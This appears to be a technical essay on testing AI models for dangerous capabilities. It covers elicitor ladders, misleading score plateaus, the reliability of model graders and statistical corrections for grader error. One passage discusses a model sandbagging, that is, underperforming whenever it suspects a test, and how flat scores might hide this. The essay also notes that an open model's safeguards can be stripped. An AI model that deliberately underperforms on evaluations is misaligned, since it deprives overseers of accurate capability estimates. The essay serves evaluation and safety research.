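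The online index *Claude Opus 4.6* reports a 399-fold speedup for the next model, Mythos Preview, compared with 190-fold for the older model. On this one task, a new scaffold had already improved the older model's result by more than that apparent gain. A developer that compared only the standard scores would have concluded that the ability first appeared in Mythos Preview, when the older model already had it.

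Barnett and Thiergart cite a larger jump from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory) in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. They suggest that future models' abilities may be easier to draw out because developers train the models to work as agents, but they call this very uncertain. Opus 4.6 is far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, yet it still gained a great deal from a better scaffold.

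Some of the help that models lack is ordinary, such as better tools. Several Anthropic employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought it had enough raw ability for entry-level research. With some human help, it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day, but it was limited by its tools and its grasp of the wider project. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes similar problems from a later test in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on biology and rare-earth scenarios. The teams reported significant operational trouble, which Anthropic linked to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and bad tools may be one reason. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around these models' weaknesses, and he doubts that the current method will catch the change in advance.

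Models can already do some of this elicitation work. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to write a scaffold that would make the much older Claude Haiku 3 better at a text-based task. Its best score was 0.975, and it was the first Claude model whose average score passed 0.9, the threshold Anthropic equates with about 8 hours of expert work. In a broader set of research tasks, it improved most over Opus 4.5 at prompting or fine-tuning small language models. But Opus 4.6 was much stronger than the models it was helping, so these results don't show that Haiku 3, or even Opus 4.5, could do the same for Opus 4.6.

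### A ladder of elicitors

Evaluators can roughly estimate how much a weak elicitor misses by comparing several elicitors of different strength. They give each one the same subject, the same kinds of method and the same limits on attempts and time. Each elicitor looks for its best method on one set of tasks, and the evaluators then score the subject with that method on a separate set. If the scores keep rising with the strength of the elicitor, the test hasn't shown the most the subject can do.

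The invented results below are for three elicitors and 100 test tasks. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in the evaluators' choice of tasks.

| Elicitor | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10% (6–17%) | 10% (6–17%) |
| Middle | 22% (15–31%) | 12% (7–20%) |
| Strongest | 35% (26–45%) | 12% (7–20%) |

An evaluator with only the weakest elicitor would report 10% for both subjects. This is a poor estimate for Subject A, which gained 12 points at the first step up the ladder and 13 at the second. Its ceiling could be 40% or 100%. If the safety case treats a score of 50% as dangerous, Subject A's result doesn't support an inability argument, even though every score is below 50%. The evaluators also can't extrapolate to a fourth elicitor, because elicitor strength has no natural unit that would make the steps equal.

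Subject B's scores suggest a ceiling near 12%, but only for the kinds of method that the three elicitors used. With 100 tasks per elicitor, the evaluators could easily miss a real difference of up to about nine points between the top two elicitors. With 1,000 tasks, that margin falls to about three points. Running both elicitors' methods on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise, because task difficulty then affects both scores alike.

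When evaluators test a subject with a series of increasingly strong elicitors, the strongest should be at least as capable as the strongest one an attacker could use, which will often be a copy of the subject. If the strongest elicitor is two generations old, scores that stay flat across the series show only that weak elicitors get similar results. Evaluators can also give a team of human experts the same subject and budget. If the experts got much higher scores, that would show that the model elicitors had missed something.

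### How a plateau can mislead

In the experiments with password-locked models, more examples from the teacher, Llama 7B, stopped helping while the locked model still performed well below its level with the password. Evaluators who didn't know about the password could have mistaken this plateau for the model's limit. The plateau depended on both the locked model and the teacher, and examples from a better teacher would have raised it.

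Scores can also plateau across several elicitors because they all use the same approach. If all three search for better prompts but none gives the subject a debugger, better wording may bring only small gains, and the scores will level off at 12%. In the Project Naptime case, a different scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, and prompt search alone might never have revealed that ability. Evaluators therefore need a separate ladder for each family of methods, and ideally one elicitor that is free to combine them. Even then, someone may later invent a method outside these families.

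On tasks with many steps, real progress in elicitation can look like a plateau. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and the subject has the same chance of success at each. Three elicitors that raise this chance to 40%, 45% and 50% will produce complete attacks about 1%, 2% and 3% of the time. On a test with 100 tasks, these results are almost impossible to tell apart. But an elicitor that raised the chance to 90% would produce a complete attack 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Scoring each step separately would show the improvement much sooner, provided the evaluators know what the steps are and the subject doesn't take another route.

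Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might be partly competent at the component skills and learn the rest from material it sees during the attack. Adding up its results on separate exercises would then understate what it could do over a long attempt with access to manuals, error messages and its own notes. A ladder with short time limits would miss this kind of learning, whichever elicitor was used.

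Impossible tasks and wrong answer keys limit the score any honest subject can get, so they can also leave every elicitor with the same score. Evaluators can run known solutions, and they can plant an ability in a model and check that the whole test detects it. They also need to make sure that a model grader isn't rejecting correct but unfamiliar work, because that would hide the improvements a stronger elicitor brought out.

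The subject may also be limiting its own score. A model that underperforms whenever it suspects a test could score the same with every elicitor. Help Net Security describes such suspicion in Mythos 5.2, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss, though suspicion alone doesn't show that a model is sandbagging. If the elicitors use only prompts, a flat result is weak evidence against sandbagging, because prompting depends on the model's cooperation. Fine-tuning on good examples depends on it less, so a flat result that persists after fine-tuning is stronger evidence, provided such examples are available.

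A plateau only covers the elicitors that existed when the evaluators ran the test. The inability argument has to hold for as long as people use the model, and stronger models will become available as elicitors during that time. Many attackers would use those models directly. But if the older model's weights are public, an attacker can strip its safeguards and improve it with help from a newer model that would refuse to carry out the attack itself. Developers can rerun the ladder when a stronger elicitor appears, but they can't undo a public release of the weights if the score has risen.

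## Grading answers the grader could not have produced

A better elicitor won't change the results if the grader marks the improved answers wrong. This is a particular risk when the subject is stronger than the grader, which then has to judge answers it could not have written. For some tasks, the grader can still check the answer easily. Finding a safe's combination may take days, but anyone can try a proposed one in seconds without knowing how it was found. Other tasks have no such test, and someone who could not plan a difficult experiment would usually struggle to tell whether another person's plan was sound.

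### Programs, answer keys and judgement

How much knowledge a grader needs depends on how the output can be checked. A program can check some outputs, such as an exploit that makes a target reveal a secret string. For others, such as a number or the name of a faulty step, experts can supply an answer key, and the grader only has to decide whether the tested model's answer means the same thing. Other outputs, such as laboratory protocols, research plans and long transcripts of an agent's work, have neither kind of check, so the grader has to rely on its own knowledge.

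| What checks the output | Example | What the grader has to know | How a correct output can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | A working exploit | Nothing | The program tests for one route and the subject took another |
| An answer key | The faulty step in a protocol | Whether two wordings mean the same thing | The key omits a valid answer |
| The grader's own knowledge | A complete protocol | Whether the method would work | The grader doesn't recognise the method |

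A model grader can disagree with people even when it only has to match an answer to a key. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test covering many subjects, researchers compared a model grader's marks with people's marks on 600 outputs. Agreement was 0.921 when the grader saw only the extracted final answer and 0.742 when it saw the full response. The gap also appeared in responses that had a complete final answer. People agreed with one another between 91% and 99% of the time, so the questions were not ambiguous.

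Evaluators can sometimes design a test so that the grader only has to compare each answer with a known correct one, rather than judge it unaided. Scientists planted the mistakes in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, so they knew the right diagnosis before any model answered. But diagnosing a planted mistake is only part of what an attacker has to do. A subject could fail at it and still write a usable protocol, or succeed and be unable to write one.

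### The case for letting a weaker grader certify failure

The argument for trusting a weaker grader's negative result has three premises. The first is that a less capable reader can spot errors, much as a diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. The second is that good answers have recognisable features. A sound protocol gives quantities, temperatures and controls, for example, so an answer without them is probably no good. The third is that specialists have already written down in the rubric what a good answer contains, so the grader only has to look for it.

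An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs evidence that the grader would have accepted a successful answer. Visible errors let a grader reject bad answers, which prevents false positives, but they don't provide this evidence, because a grader that rejected every answer would also catch every error. The evidence has to come from recognizable signs of success or from the rubric.

### Errors that don't show in the answer

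Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what a grader saw to test how easily it could detect errors. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. The reply was fluent and cautious, and a model grader that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the grader also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

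On a larger collection, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Their three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, where guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing documents.

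With the right documents, a very limited grader can be enough. Kumar and colleagues built a checker around a small model that only tests whether a statement follows from a text. It found 92.7% of the errors in one set of answers, compared with 91.5% for a large language model given the same documents. But it performed close to chance on summaries, because they paraphrase their sources.

Kumar and colleagues' findings call for some caution because they work for a company, Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions they derived from their theory failed. Of the 81 specific claims they wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met the standard they had set. The comparison with and without documents doesn't depend on the theory, but it mainly concerns answers that a system drew from a known text, and no single document settles whether a new laboratory protocol would work.

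Long transcripts are closer to their experiments. A grader that reads only an agent's final report is in the same position as the grader that saw only the reply about the second floor. The UK AI Security Institute likewise lacked many of the summaries of Astra's reasoning, which might have shown why an attack failed.

### Grading questions the grader gets wrong

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined how a grader's marks depend on whether it knows the answer. The researchers used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test and 160 new questions about business and finance, for which specialists wrote the answers. Six models answered every question, giving 1,200 responses, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each one. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

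Five of the six models then graded the remaining responses without a key, with a key they had written themselves, and with a human-written key. The table shows their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Grader | Questions | No key | Grader's own key | Human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | It answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
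| GPT-4o | It answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | It answered correctly | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | It answered incorrectly | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | It answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | It answered incorrectly | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without an answer key, all three graders did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. Having them write their own key first did not fix this, since a grader that gets a question wrong usually writes a wrong key. When a grader can answer most of the questions, its average accuracy across all of them hides this weakness. In a dangerous-capability test, the worrying model is one that can solve tasks the grader can't, and an unaided grader's marks are least reliable on those tasks.

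A good answer key largely closed the gap. Krumdick and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, when given high-quality keys, agreed with people more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written ones. The keys had to be right, but people didn't have to write them, since answers that GPT-4o had written and people had checked worked about as well.

The figures for the human-written key probably overstate the grader's performance somewhat. The analysts had the same key in front of them when they marked the responses, so the grader's agreement with them partly reflects the shared key. The models also date from around 2024, and better graders now exist.

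A more recent experiment suggests that better graders alone don't solve the problem. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which absorb light with a family of crystalline materials. The researchers computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records, so the answer key did not depend on anyone's opinion. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

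Claude Opus 5.5, which is far stronger than Qwen3-14B, graded these answers almost perfectly with the computed key, with a kappa of 0.982. Without the key, its kappa was 0.557. Giving it passages from the scientific literature raised this only to 0.576, since eight passages can't show the median efficiency across hundreds of papers. It did no better than chance on questions that compared materials or asked about trends over time.

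Opus 5.5 was also consistent, giving the same verdict 97.3% of the time when it regraded 300 answers without the key. Evaluators who used only a Regnault-style consistency check would have found little wrong with the grader.

### Good work that the grader doesn't recognise

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of whether success has marks that a model can recognise. The researchers asked 105 people with experience of writing AI research papers to compare pairs of anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. Nine AI systems wrote some of the drafts, and people wrote the others. The experts chose the better draft for overall usefulness and on four narrower criteria, and the researchers converted about 3,000 of these judgements into chess-style ratings.

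The experts rated the human drafts highest for overall usefulness, at 1,669, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 1,449. Zhao and colleagues then had a model, Qwen3 235B, judge 500 of the comparisons. It rated GPT-5.2 at 2,490 and the human drafts at 310, which put them eighth out of ten. The experts had ranked Qwen3's own reviews seventh, so it was judging human work that they considered better than its own.

This reversal affected only the human drafts. Among the nine AI systems, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places, so the grader could evidently distinguish good machine-written reviews from poor ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it treated the fluency typical of models as quality, while the experts cared more about how a review organised its field and whether it identified worthwhile gaps.

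The result has mixed implications for an inability argument. It shows that a grader can miss real quality in an unfamiliar form. But GPT-5.2, a stronger subject than Qwen3 235B, received the highest rating of all, perhaps because it wrote in a style the grader favoured. A fluent AI subject might therefore get too much credit for its prose, and is more likely to lose credit for an unusual method, a terse answer or a plan that departs from the textbook.

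The experts were also an imperfect standard. Two experts agreed about overall usefulness 86% of the time, but only 56% of the time about whether citations supported the claims. A grader can't be much more accurate than the labels researchers measure it against, so a low score on citation support is hard to interpret.

### How much expertise a key or rubric can carry

An answer key helps only if the grader follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took factual questions from four collections, replaced the right answers in the keys with wrong ones, and asked 13 models to grade against the altered keys. A grader that followed its instructions would accept answers that matched the altered key and reject all others.

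Many graders did not follow the answer key when its correct answer was replaced with a different one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original key to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. Most of the drop came from rejecting answers that matched the replacement key. Larger models followed the replacement key no more reliably than smaller ones, and detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step prompts did not fix the problem. Models trained to reason at length did better. Accuracy for the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the reasoning version's fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

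These experiments used a knowledgeable grader and a false key, whereas a dangerous-capability test is more likely to involve a true key and a mistaken grader. One condition came closer to this by using questions on which the grader had disagreed with the original key. Graders were about as accurate when the key contained the original answer as when it contained their own. Their mistaken answers therefore seem to have interfered less than their well-established knowledge did, perhaps because they held those answers less firmly. A grader that was confidently wrong, for instance because a new laboratory method had overturned a rule it learned in training, might still reject a correct answer even with the correct key.

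An answer key can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied open-ended factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Out of 624 answers, graders that used only those lists accepted 5 wrong ones and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the lists left out valid answers. The paper also estimates, from a separate sample, that about 30% of the answers marked wrong by comparison with a list were factually correct.

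Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the grader independent facts as well as the list. Their system searched Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer could not influence what it found. On new questions, it rejected about 8% of correct answers, compared with 20% for the best grader that used only the list, but it accepted more wrong answers, about 7% instead of 3%. This is a good trade-off for an inability argument. However, an encyclopedia will rarely be enough to determine whether an advanced biology protocol works.

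Answer keys are least useful when a task has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues gave a grader a news article and a correct summary of it, then asked the grader to find mistakes in a different summary. Having the article improved the grader's precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding the correct summary erased 82% of that improvement. The grader presumably treated harmless differences as errors. A reference answer did help on questions with a single answer. Two competent scientists may write laboratory protocols with different reagents, timings and equipment, so grading against one reference protocol could penalise a subject for choosing another that works.

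Specialists often write a list of criteria instead. For *ProfBench*, experts including chemistry and physics PhDs judged more than 7,000 pairs of a response and a criterion. Judging one criterion at a time is easier than judging a whole report, but according to the benchmark's full title, its rubrics still require professional knowledge both to answer and to judge. For example, a criterion for a protocol might be "keeps the sample cold enough throughout". A grader can apply it only if it knows what temperature is cold enough and can work out when the sample would warm up. A more precise criterion requires less knowledge from the grader, but is also more likely to exclude a method the specialists didn't think of.

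Examples of expert judgements can supply some of what a rubric leaves out. Zhao and colleagues gave their grader earlier comparisons on similar topics or with a similar structure, along with research gaps taken from human drafts. Its alignment with the experts rose from 0.467 to 0.792 for overall usefulness and from 0.430 to 0.842 for research suggestions. The grader also outperformed a version given the same number of randomly chosen examples. Some of the gain may have come from seeing text from the human drafts, which the experts preferred. The approach also requires experts who can recognise good work.

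Even a professional exam may not give a model enough guidance to grade answers well when the rules leave room for interpretation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the grades another model gave them differed substantially from the human examiners'.

### Which mistake graders make more often

Weak graders without an answer key err mostly by accepting wrong answers. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave its own answers to one set of questions a score of 0.81 when it had no evidence to consult and 0.64 when it had search results. Graded against the answer key, those answers scored 0.63. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders wrongly accepted their own answers more often than those of other models, especially without a human-written key.

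Stronger graders, and those with incomplete keys, tend to reject too much. The results from Han and colleagues show the change across graders.

| Grader | Material it had | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed key | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Passages from the literature | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% |
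| Qwen3-14B | Computed key | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Without the key, Opus 5.5 was nearly three times as likely to reject a correct answer as to accept a wrong one. It still scored the systems slightly too high overall, at 23.0% against a true 20.4%, because wrong answers were so common that it accepted about 400 of them and rejected only about 280 correct ones. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought it a fairly accurate, slightly lenient grader.

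With the same error rates, Opus 5.5 would understate the score of a stronger subject. If the subject were right 80% of the time, Opus 5.5 would report a score of about 58% (0.8 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 0.111). These rates overstate any true score below about 27% and understate any above it. So a grader that erred on the side of caution by overstating the ability of last year's weak model could greatly understate that of this year's strong one, even if the grader hadn't changed.

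Wrongly rejected answers probably get less attention because many people who use model graders worry about inflated scores, and because only someone who can tell that an answer was right can find a wrong rejection. Successes can also be too rare to study. Suppose experts check a grader's marks on 200 protocols, of which only three would work. A grader that rejected all 200 would agree with the experts 98.5% of the time. A grader that rejects 30% of correct answers would still have about a one in three chance of accepting all three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). High agreement in such a test is almost no evidence that the grader can recognise success.

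Evaluators can add to the problem by counting a grader's uncertainty as a failed answer. Feng and colleagues found that when graders replied that they could not judge an answer, the answer was correct between 79% and 89% of the time. Counting those answers as failures would make a capable subject look weaker than it is.

### Checking graders in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

The solar-cell experiment comes from materials chemistry, and its lesson about answer keys probably carries over to other quantitative questions in chemistry. It is less informative about tests of weapons knowledge, because its answers are numbers, lists and comparisons from published data, while a weapons test may ask whether an untried synthesis would succeed. The model being tested was also weak, so the experiment doesn't show how Opus 5.5 would treat correct answers that only a stronger model could give.

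Developers' own checks often focus on answers that scored well. SecureBio sensibly reviewed the Astra response that had earned full credit, in case it was a false positive. But an argument that a model lacks a capability also requires experts to look for good answers among those the grader rejected. Anthropic has warned that its DNA-design scorer could reject valid approaches, so experts might find some.

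Wrong rejections are relatively easy to measure in cybersecurity. Evaluators can collect exploits that a program has confirmed, have people write an accurate report on each one, and ask the grader to judge the reports without running anything. Any rejection is then a mistake, because all the reports are accurate. Including exploits that work in unusual ways would show whether the grader recognises only familiar forms of success.

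In biology, evaluators could test the grader on protocols that laboratories have carried out, including some published after the grader's training data ended. They would need to rewrite the protocols in the subject's style, or the grader might respond to the polish of a published method. They would also have to choose harmless procedures of similar difficulty, because few people should handle validated instructions for dangerous ones. A grader that recognises a good protocol for a harmless virus might not recognise one for a dangerous virus, particularly if its safety training makes it reluctant to engage with the material.

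## Correcting for grader error, and where correction stops working

Once evaluators have tested a grader on answers of known quality, they can use its error rates to correct its scores. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It also works well for model graders, provided the error rates measured in testing hold for the answers being graded.

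### The correction formula

The formula uses the grader's sensitivity, s (the share of truly successful answers it accepts), and its specificity, c (the share of failed answers it rejects). Suppose the subject truly succeeds on a share t of the tasks. The grader correctly accepts s·t of all the answers and mistakenly accepts (1 − c)(1 − t), so the observed pass rate p is:

p = s·t + (1 − c)(1 − t)

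Collecting the terms in t, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives p = (s + c − 1)t + (1 − c). The true rate is therefore:

t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Real figures for s and c come from a set of answers that both people and the grader have marked. In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered questions about South Korean fire-safety law and then graded its own answers against official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers also marked the answers. Neither was a legal specialist, but they had the official replies and the relevant documents, and they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88).

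| | People judged it correct | People judged it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader rejected | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Of every 100 answers, 72.0 were correct, and the grader accepted 61.2 of them, so s = 0.85. It rejected 27.1 of the 28.0 incorrect answers, so c ≈ 0.97. It therefore reported a pass rate of 62.1% instead of the true 72.0%. According to Chae and colleagues, most of the wrong rejections happened when the official answer was short and the model's answer gave more detail.

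Suppose the same grader passes 20% of a new set of answers. With the unrounded c of 0.968, the corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1), or about 20%. The correction changes almost nothing because this grader's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out when the true rate is near 18%. An evaluator might reasonably conclude that the raw score was fine.

That conclusion depends on the sensitivity of 0.85, which came from questions with official answers. Graders can recognise far fewer correct answers when the tasks are beyond their ability. The table shows what an observed 20% would mean at lower sensitivities, with specificity unchanged.

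| Sensitivity | True pass rate when the grader reports 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20.5% |
| 0.70 | 25.1% |
| 0.50 | 35.9% |
| 0.30 | 62.7% |
| 0.20 | 100% |

The grader's marks are consistent with every row. Finding out which row is right requires people who can mark the hard tasks correctly, and the evaluators may have used a model grader because they had too few such people.

They can still work out how low the sensitivity would have to be to overturn their conclusion. If the safety case sets the danger threshold at a true pass rate of 50%, rearranging the formula gives a break-even sensitivity of (0.20 + 0.968 − 1) / 0.50 + (1 − 0.968), or about 0.37. The observed 20% therefore supports an inability argument only if the grader marks more than 37% of the subject's correct answers as correct.

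### Small denominators and zero scores

The formula divides by s + c − 1, known as Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The correction also requires a grader that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. A grader with s = 0.30 and c = 0.70 accepts 30% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its scores carry no information about which answers are correct.

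Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It starts from this approximate variance, where n is the number of answers the grader marked, m₀ is the number of wrong answers used to measure specificity, and m₁ is the number of correct answers used to measure sensitivity:

Var(t) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + t²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

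Suppose the legal error rates came from 100 labelled answers, 72 correct and 28 wrong, and the grader then accepted 20% of 1,000 more. The corrected rate of 20.5% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. If the sensitivity measured on the 72 correct answers had been 0.30, the corrected rate would be 63%, with a margin of about 28 points. Grading more answers would barely help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled ones.

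Lee and colleagues also suggest how to divide a fixed budget of expert labels between correct and wrong answers to make the interval as narrow as possible. When the observed score is low, most of the labels go to wrong answers. With the legal grader's error rates, an observed score of 5% and a budget of 200 labels, their rule assigns about 180 labels to wrong answers and 20 to correct ones. This is efficient if the sensitivity is already roughly known. But if the grader accepts 17 of the 20 correct answers, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. An inability argument depends mainly on sensitivity, so evaluators making one should assign more labels to correct answers than the rule recommends.

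A reported rate of zero is the hardest to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined model judges that screen conversations with transaction-handling agents, and in its main batch the judge reported a rate of 0%. For a rate of zero, the correction formula returns zero or a negative number, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data.

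The same problem arises in a capability test. If a grader rejects all 200 of a subject's answers, the share it would accept in the long run is probably below about 1.5%, the 95% upper confidence bound. Dividing that bound by the grader's sensitivity, s, gives an upper limit on the subject's true success rate of 1.7% if s is 0.85, 5% if s is 0.30 and 30% if s is 0.05. If s is unknown, the test sets no upper limit on the true success rate.

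The sensitivity must also apply to the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* estimated that its judge missed about four in five patterns of failure, but its scores counted single turns of conversation, so the paper treats its corrected figures only as rough illustrations. The units can also differ in a biology rubric. Suppose a protocol must meet all ten criteria, and a grader recognises each one 95% of the time, independently. The grader will pass a perfect protocol only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the sensitivity to use in the formula is 0.60.

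### Combining a few expert labels with many model grades

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use expert labels. Experts mark a small random sample of the answers, and the model grades both that sample and a much larger set. The average difference between the experts' marks and the model's marks on the sample is an estimate of the model's bias. Adding that difference to the model's average on the large set gives the corrected rate:

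corrected rate = model's pass rate on the large set + (experts' pass rate − model's pass rate) on the sample

Suppose a grader accepts 22% of 5,000 answers. Experts mark 200 other answers, chosen at random, and accept 52 of them. The grader accepts 36 of those 52 and 4 of the remaining 148, so its pass rate on the sample is 20%, 6 points below the experts' 26%. Adding those 6 points to the 22% gives a corrected rate of 28%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The experts' 200 labels alone would give 26% with a margin of about 6 points, and matching the smaller margin would take about 370 expert labels.

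The method helps when the grader and the experts give the same mark to most answers. The difference between their marks then varies less from answer to answer than the marks themselves do, so a small sample can estimate the average difference more precisely than the average mark. If the grader and the experts often disagree, the method can give a less precise estimate than the experts' labels alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the grader's marks less weight when they are less informative.

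This method needs a random sample, which will contain few correct answers if the subject rarely succeeds. Evaluators could add known successes to the sample, but the average difference between the experts' and the grader's scores would then no longer be representative of the subject's answers.

The Rogan–Gladen formula allows this kind of enrichment because it uses separate error rates for correct and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues simulated a test with a true pass rate of 50% and varied the rate among the labelled answers from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only the formula stayed unbiased across that range.

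Correcting a grader's scores makes them less precise. Lee and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of human labels is better used to measure a grader's error rates and correct its scores or to mark the test answers directly. On a chatbot benchmark, direct marking was more precise for all seven graders they tried, although Claude Opus 4.6 was almost good enough for correction to do better. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

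In their analysis, if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and the grader can mark unlimited answers, correction is more precise than direct marking only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. When evaluators expect a subject to fail nearly everything, they expect a pass rate below that range, so the experts' time is usually better spent marking the subject's answers directly.

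### A limit on how much a weaker judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This holds even if the judge's grades are free and unlimited.

The theorem has several conditions. Every answer either passes or fails, and the experts mark a random sample. The method must be unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, and it must treat the judge as a black box, without modelling which questions the judge finds difficult. Let a be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is true, and t the subject's true pass rate. The theorem applies when:

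0.5 ≤ a ≤ t

Comparing a with t is a comparison of ability only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When judging is much easier, as when checking a safe's combination rather than finding it, a weak judge can be right more often than the subject and save far more labels.

The proof begins with the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that sets a minimum on the variance of any unbiased estimate. Dorner and colleagues showed that the refined version of prediction-powered inference reaches that minimum. With unlimited grades from the judge, the share of labels this method saves equals ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The rest of the proof must show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the subject.

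Suppose the subject gets 95 of 100 answers right. A judge no more accurate than the subject makes at least five mistakes. In the best case for the estimate, it rejects all five wrong answers, and its five mistakes are correct answers that it also rejects. Only half of its ten rejections are justified, and ρ² is about 0.47. If the subject gets 80 answers right and the judge makes 20 mistakes, ρ² is at most 0.375. Because the judge always makes at least as many errors as there are failures to find, ρ² approaches one half only as both the subject and the judge approach perfection.

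The limit on the share of labels saved rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the subject could save up to three quarters of the labels. On yes-or-no questions, the limit falls to one ninth if the subject correctly answers every question the judge does, and more. Whenever such a subject is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake and accepts the answer, so the only answers it rejects are correct ones. The judge also ranks several such subjects in reverse order of accuracy, because it rejects each additional correct answer.

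The theorem doesn't cover subjects with a true pass rate below 50%, and inability arguments usually claim a low rate. At such rates, a grader that rejects everything is right more often than the subject, but it saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues give another limit that still applies. If the average of the grader's sensitivity and specificity is at least 0.5, the share of labels saved can't exceed the lower of the two. A grader that recognises 30% of correct answers can therefore save at most 30% of the labels, however many answers it marks.

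With the legal grader's measured error rates and a true pass rate of 72%, ρ² is 0.57, so the grader could save up to 57% of the labels. It was right 88.3% of the time, more often than the subject, so the theorem's limit of one half did not apply. In the hypothetical case with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a true pass rate of 63%, it could save only about 10%, so it would lose most of its value when evaluators need help with difficult answers.

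### The savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues used correlations measured on real benchmarks to calculate the most labels a model judge could save. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B acted as judges by supplying the answer key. They could save more than half the labels only when the model being tested was the far weaker Llama 2 7B. They often fell well short of half, even when the tested model was somewhat weaker than the judge. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots with expert marks, GPT-4 came close to half in some cases but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, even the strongest model in the comparison could not save half the labels when judging the weakest.

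Dividing the test by subject didn't change this much. Claude was stronger than GPT-4 overall, but when judging it could save more than half the labels in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 405B could do so in only one. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain yes or no helped, but a judge weaker than the model it graded still saved less than half the labels. Earlier research that Dorner and colleagues reviewed found that model grades rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%, which is equivalent to saving a third of them.

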